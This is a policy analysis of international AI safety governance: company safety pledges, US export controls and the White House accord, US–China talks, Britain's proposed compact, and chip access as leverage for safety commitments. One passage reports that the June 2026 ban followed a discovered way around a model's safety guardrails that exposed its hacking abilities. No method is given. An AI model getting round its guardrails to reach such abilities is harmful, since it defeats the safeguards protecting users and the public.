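Anthropic was the first large developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations on its own, including the decision to consider a pause. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later revisions, up to version 3.4.

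At Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The same text allows a company to revise its approach if it explains the change publicly, so a signatory can follow the agreed procedure while giving up much of the original promise. An MTCR adherent can also change its mind, but it can't raise the range and payload at which the guidelines begin to apply, because the members set those figures.

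The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some developers now make restraint depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and its grades are the judgments of a small panel, but the companies' published policies show the changes.

Conditional promises have a serious argument in their favor. A developer that stops alone loses customers and influence, and someone else may still release the dangerous model a few months later. A promise that a company would abandon under that pressure protects nobody, and dropping it openly at least stops others from relying on it. But if a company can decide for itself whether its competitors are being careful enough, it can nearly always find one that isn't.

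By courtesy, MTCR members avoid undercutting one another when one refuses a sale. The Seoul signatories have no comparable arrangement. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, so a single capable holdout could release the rest from the obligation to stop. They had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

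### A voluntary American framework, and an export ban

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre notes. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says that in practice the measure forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market. Anthropic probably could not separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough to block only the foreign users. The models returned on 1 July.

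The threat affected others before then. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but OpenAI still complied. Israel had likewise made its missile pledge soon after Washington punished Israel's South African customer.

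Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about what to call this. A writer for Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block such a system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The two views are compatible, because a company might win in court and still prefer to cooperate to avoid losing sales during the case.

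The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework tests models' hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the test measures or a starting date. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

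Keeping some of the tests secret may be justified, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But secrecy prevents other governments from copying the framework. Anyone could read the MTCR's guidelines and list, so Cyprus could adopt them long before it became an adherent. A foreign government that wanted comparable controls on frontier models would not know what Washington considered comparable.

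The administration did publish a second set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee.

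The outside audit is stricter than anything in the Seoul text, which only requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". But the four layers set no level of risk at which a company must stop, and the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". All six signatories are American, and the accord offers foreign developers nothing for adopting the same controls.

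### Washington and Beijing give different accounts

The United States and China began a more formal exchange in autumn 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)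 found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

China's missile pledge of November 1991 also began with differing accounts, and the letter Washington then obtained did not end the argument. The AI talks had not produced even a letter by early December 2026. Neither government has disclosed what it offered the other, so there is no good evidence yet of why they agreed to talk. The incident channel is the most concrete result, because officials on both sides will know whether the other side uses it.

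### Britain proposes a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
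- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principles themselves are hardly more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards will give a better idea of whether a government could sign the compact without changing anything.

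Independent checking is likely to be the hardest guardrail to agree on. The United States keeps its testing framework secret, and the Chinese developers that promised safety frameworks at Seoul have not published them. Britain has no AI law of its own and has decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The EU legislated first, through its AI Act, and can enforce its rules against foreign developers without their governments' agreement.

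The one thing Burnham has to offer is the institute's expertise, which he said he would open to other countries. This could help governments that want to test models but have nobody to do it, much as American training helped poorer states set up export licensing. It will matter less to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, so getting them to sign another joint statement is realistic, but neither has yet accepted outside checks on its developers in an international agreement.

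Even willing governments would have a technical problem, because inspectors do not yet have a test that can establish that a frontier model is safe. Export control officers, by contrast, can measure a rocket's range and payload. The institute warned that current AI safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

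## Could access to chips bring holdouts into AI safety commitments?

The Seoul commitments and the proposed Manchester Compact give reluctant governments and companies little reason to sign. Access to chips might be a stronger incentive. A few countries supply nearly all advanced chips, and they could agree to sell only to buyers that accept safety rules. American chip rules have so far required buyers to guard the chips and screen their customers, but not to test their models, so researchers' proposals are the best guide to how a safety condition might work.

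### What the proposals offer and ask for

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country's regulators to deal with companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The suggested threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁴ calculations in training, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

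Certified countries would trade freely with one another in AI products and chips. They would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The organisation could also require each country to write these trade bans into its own law. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. With the bans already in law, governments would instead need to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, it could still set off a chain of departures.

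*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety standards. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not protect a buyer for long, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on just one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would start with a register of chips, then add audits and security features, and withhold chips from outsiders only at the end, perhaps after decades.

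Other proposals differ in whom they would reward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let an international council set the terms of chip exports. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, relies more on the threat of action by other states, which members could avoid while still making and owning chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes a much smaller change to American rules, aimed at chip companies.

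| Proposal | Reward | Condition | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products and chips | Licensing of models, developers and data centres, possibly with trade bans on uncertified countries | An international body checks countries; national regulators check companies |
| Belfield | Imports of the most advanced chips | Safety regulation that meets international standards, and tracking of chips | An International AI Agency |
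| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip imports within agreed quantities | Reports on users and uses, and chips with secure identifiers | Participating states, with inspections of major buyers |
| If Anyone Builds It | Freedom to make and own chips | Monitoring of chip production and use | The treaty's own monitoring body |
| rebuilding.tech | A higher yearly limit on chip exports to a single firm | Chips with features that help detect smuggling or hinder misuse | BIS, the American licensing agency |

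*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that begins with cooperation between the United States and China. The agreement would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. National authorities would find the clusters, and international inspectors would check that the authorities had done so honestly.

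Some researchers would build the condition into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips whose use outsiders can verify, which would be installed first in "tier 2" countries and later under an international body. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that development banks could pay for such chips in public health systems and similar services, much as the United States paid to train export control officers in poorer countries. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the necessary tools, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

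### When a state would sign and when it would comply

A simple model separates the decision to pledge from the decision to implement. A state pledges if

pA + S > C

where A is the value of access to chips, p is the chance that the supplier keeps its word, S is the value of the penalties the state avoids by signing, and C is the cost of signing, such as retaliation by another power. Having signed, it implements the rules only if

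q(pA + S) > I

where q is the chance that others detect a violation and punish it by withdrawing those benefits. I is the cost of implementing the rules, minus whatever the state itself gains from safer AI.

The table applies the model to three imaginary states. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars a year. For the tool maker, "access" means American parts and technology, and the pledge is not to supply its machines to countries without safety rules.

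| | Chip importer | Tool maker | State with its own chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of access (A) | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance the supplier keeps its word (p) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Penalties avoided (S) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Benefit of signing (pA + S) | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of signing (C) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of detection and punishment (q) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss from cheating, q(pA + S) | 7 | 7 | 1.2 |
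| Cost of implementing (I) | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Result | Signs and implements | Signs but does not fully implement | Does not sign |

The importer's behaviour depends heavily on the supplier's reliability. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the benefit of signing falls to 6. The importer still signs, but it then cheats, because it would lose only 3 by cheating, less than the 4 it would spend on implementing the rules. An unreliable supplier can therefore still get importers to sign even when it can no longer get them to follow the rules.

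The tool maker would comply with a narrower demand. If it could keep servicing machines it had already sold, the rules would cost it 5 instead of 8, which is less than the expected loss of 7 from refusing. The Netherlands and Japan accepted roughly this kind of compromise in 2023.

Trust in the supplier would not be enough to make the state with its own chips comply. If it were certain that the supplier would keep its word, its benefit would rise to 11 and it would sign. But it would still lose only 3.3 by cheating, compared with 15 by holding back its own AI development. More chips would not easily close that gap. If the government became convinced that unsafe AI threatened its own survival, however, I could become negative, and the state would then follow the rules without any reward.

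The model treats each state separately, but a country's gain from restraint may depend on whether its rival also holds back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development agreed by two rival countries. Both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

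Gan finds that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so a side that cheated could catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it began cheating at the start, but less than six months if it began after two years. The agreement can hold for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start. These numbers depend on assumed values, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact durations.

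### How likely inspectors are to catch a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling hardware. They think inspectors could monitor known data centres, because these could be shut down as a last resort, and track new chips, because so few factories make them. Finding hidden data centres is much harder.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. From above, a site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts but none below. Yet Trager and colleagues would license sites with about 1,000 chips, and the draft US–China agreement would cover clusters of 17. Inspectors could not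 rule out that a government had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

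Governments could introduce ways to verify where chips are, who uses them and for what in about a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Private companies would do much of the work because BIS has few staff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that early location checks are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to show that a chip is probably in the wrong country, except near borders.

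A chip's location doesn't show whether a developer has tested its model, and no test can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. Inspectors are therefore less likely to catch a breach of safety rules than a diverted shipment.

Detection also has to lead to punishment. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how to respond to a violation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that shared export controls could hold up if a country later decided to break the agreement. US dealings with China over missiles show that a government can have good intelligence about a violation and still waive the penalty.

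### Safety rules restrain a state's own development

Israel, China and India mainly promised to limit what they sold to others, and all three kept their own missiles and nuclear weapons. AI safety rules might stop a state from training a model that its own companies or armed forces want, which would be a much larger sacrifice. The history of export pledges may therefore make chip access look more persuasive than it would be.

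Holdouts that want chips are arguably more like buyers of nuclear goods than like states that adopt a supplier regime's rules from outside. Most of those buyers have accepted inspection of their whole nuclear programme in return for supply. South Africa and Argentina even gave up rocket programmes. Belfield's proposed agreement follows the nuclear model.

This reply works best for countries that want to use AI more than to lead in it, and for rules that require testing rather than a halt. South Africa's rocket had almost no customers, while governments and investors expect frontier AI to be enormously valuable. India mattered more to the United States than most buyers did, and it got nuclear trade without opening its whole nuclear programme to inspection.

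### The main suppliers may be the main holdouts

American companies design most of the leading AI chips and build the most capable public models. If the United States rejects international safety rules, no other chip supplier can easily make it comply. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, which made the IAEA easier to govern. They expect the great powers' interests in AI to diverge more.

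Other countries can still withhold access to their markets. Trager and colleagues' import ban would apply to American products if the United States had no certificate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly proposes that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards. The EU already uses its market this way by requiring foreign developers to obey the AI Act.

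A wider ban would hurt the countries that imposed it, because their companies would lose some of the best AI services. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory also withhold chips, memory or tools. But their suppliers rely on American technology, and in the fight over the MATCH Act, Washington is pressuring them rather than the reverse. Market access is therefore a partial answer. It is most likely to produce rules that American companies follow when they sell abroad, as many already do in Europe.

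### Models and algorithms spread more easily than missiles

Anyone can copy a model's weights once a developer has published them, whereas a missile needs a factory and a launcher. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips but released a highly competitive model more cheaply than its American rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls controls on computing hardware "structurally transient" for this reason.

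Chatham House proposes adding other controls to those on chips: thresholds for training, limits on how people can use a model, and identity checks for cloud customers. Evading all three is harder than evading one. The paper proposing the draft treaty suggests that members could also bar outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet.

Chips still matter after a model has leaked, because serving it to millions of people takes a lot of computing power. The most capable new models also need far more computing power than older ones. Conditional access to chips could therefore influence the leading developers for some years, but it would do little about a dangerous model that people could already download and run on modest hardware.

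### Denial encourages substitutes

A buyer that fears losing access has a reason to develop its own supply. Lind and Mastanduno think this is a greater problem with China than it was with the Soviet Union, because Chinese companies are absorbing restricted technology and improving on it. Huawei recovered from American sanctions by developing its own products and, in their view, arguably became stronger.

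Adding conditions may speed this up. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring could shorten China's dependence on American chips, and with it the time the conditions have any force.

Belfield replies that existing controls already give China this incentive, and that a conditional offer would at least add a way to regain access. That argument dates from 2024, before Washington reopened some sales, but later events partly support it. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips even when the United States was willing to sell Nvidia's H200. Replacing foreign chips also takes time. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million of the chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Access was still valuable that year, but will probably become less valuable each year as Chinese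 production grows.

### Companies have to comply too

A government can sign an agreement without controlling the companies that build AI, just as China made missile commitments without controlling its exporters. Trager and colleagues propose judging whether a country can enforce its rules as well as whether it has passed them. Supplier governments can also set conditions for companies directly. BIS lists approved users in the UAE by name, and G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers while it was seeking American technology.

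The closest real case of access depending on safety is the American export ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), reports suggest that the cause was a newly discovered way around the safety guardrails, which exposed the models' hacking abilities. When foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model, it had tighter guardrails. The episode suggests that a government can get a company to change a model quickly by blocking its sales, at least when the company is within its jurisdiction.

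Companies can also respond to safety rules in ways that make them less effective. Tang and Tran report that a developer might divide a large job among about ten clusters to stay below a monitoring threshold. Regulators might then have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would bring more ordinary researchers under surveillance. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if audits make safety research more productive, competing labs feel safer and race faster, which loses 26–34 per cent of the safety gain. A rule that also limits speed would avoid this, but companies would resist it more.

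### A Gulf importer

The UAE most closely resembles the importer in the model. It depends on foreign chips for its planned data centres and has already accepted detailed American conditions. It has signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it is a holdout only in that it has no binding duty to test frontier models.

A requirement to publish safety frameworks and allow outside tests would probably be a small burden on the UAE compared with losing its chips. Chinese suppliers could not easily replace those chips while struggling to meet demand at home. The UAE would have reason to implement the rules as well as sign them, provided inspectors could check the tests and not just the chips' location.

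The condition could also reach beyond Emirati companies. Under Trager and colleagues' licensing rules, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could not serve an unlicensed developer from any country, including an American one. This would make host countries useful enforcers, but Washington might not want them to supervise American companies.

The main weakness of this approach is doubt about whether the United States will be a reliable supplier. Chatham House argues that frequent changes in US policy give friendly governments reason to diversify their suppliers. Belfield also expects that Gulf states could resent rules that limit their access. A safety condition would be more credible if the supplier published the standard and promised several years of access to any country that met it. The UAE doesn't have that assurance under its current terms, because its two approved companies may lose their places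 in April 2027.

### China

Few of the conditions for a bargain hold in China's case. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted export controls lifted. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says the United States rejected trading chips for safety then and should do so again. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favors keeping export controls out of the talks.

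Beijing may now want such a deal less than it did in 2024. Chip controls were absent from the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency. China can also apply pressure. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets Washington's decision to resume sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip as partly a response to Chinese leverage, including control over licences for critical raw materials.

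In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let American companies sell high-end chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, as FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports. The licence conditions that Tang and Tran describe protect American supply and restrict resale and military use, but none requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. If the United States later wanted China to adopt safety rules, it would have to offer something more, such as newer chips.

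If Washington sold China enough chips to win its agreement, the agreement could become harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Distrust also makes signing harder. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A column in Jewish World Review mentions a similar warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Linking chip access to safety commitments would seem to confirm that suspicion. American officials also value their lead. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted the two sides would be having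 the same discussions if China were as far ahead.

A shared interest in avoiding disasters is a better basis for cooperation than access to chips. Singer proposes narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks, and notes that an Anthropic co-founder considered Shanghai AI Lab's test results similar to his own company's. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls a comparable approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would have its own reasons to comply, so neither would need to offer the other an incentive. But talks alone would not persuade either government to stop developing a model it considered valuable and safe enough.

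### The United States

No supplier can offer the United States better AI chips than it already has, so the value of access in the model is close to zero. Other countries can instead offer it access to their markets and restraint by its main rival.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader has more to lose by stopping, but it can also pause more safely than the size of its lead suggests. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead stays ahead for 12 months after it stops, because the follower had learned much of what it knew from the leader's advances. This gives the United States some time to test whether China would reciprocate, though it would eventually lose its lead if it kept pausing alone.

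The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't perform that test. It asks six American companies for internal controls and an independent outside audit, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop new models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes from its model that the accord will not slow the race. Foreign markets could push American companies further towards outside testing. A verified agreement with China seems more likely to lead to limits on development itself, because it would reduce the fear of falling behind.

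### A company that refuses to sign

Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony for the accord but did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks, so declining to sign the accord does not make them holdouts on safety generally. The accord is voluntary and contains no provision for withholding chips from companies that stay out.

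Belfield suggests that governments could let companies assemble very large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to safety oversight. This would seriously threaten any developer that has to keep buying new chips. Applying it to American companies would probably require a new law, and the government would have to be willing to hold back some of the country's most successful firms.

Washington could act sooner on a foreign company such as DeepSeek, which did not sign the safety commitments at Seoul. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already requires licences for chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers, and BIS could make those licences depend on safety tests. DeepSeek might accept the tests if it needed a large cluster abroad. It could also spread its work among smaller providers or use Chinese chips, and the testing condition would give it another reason to do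 so.
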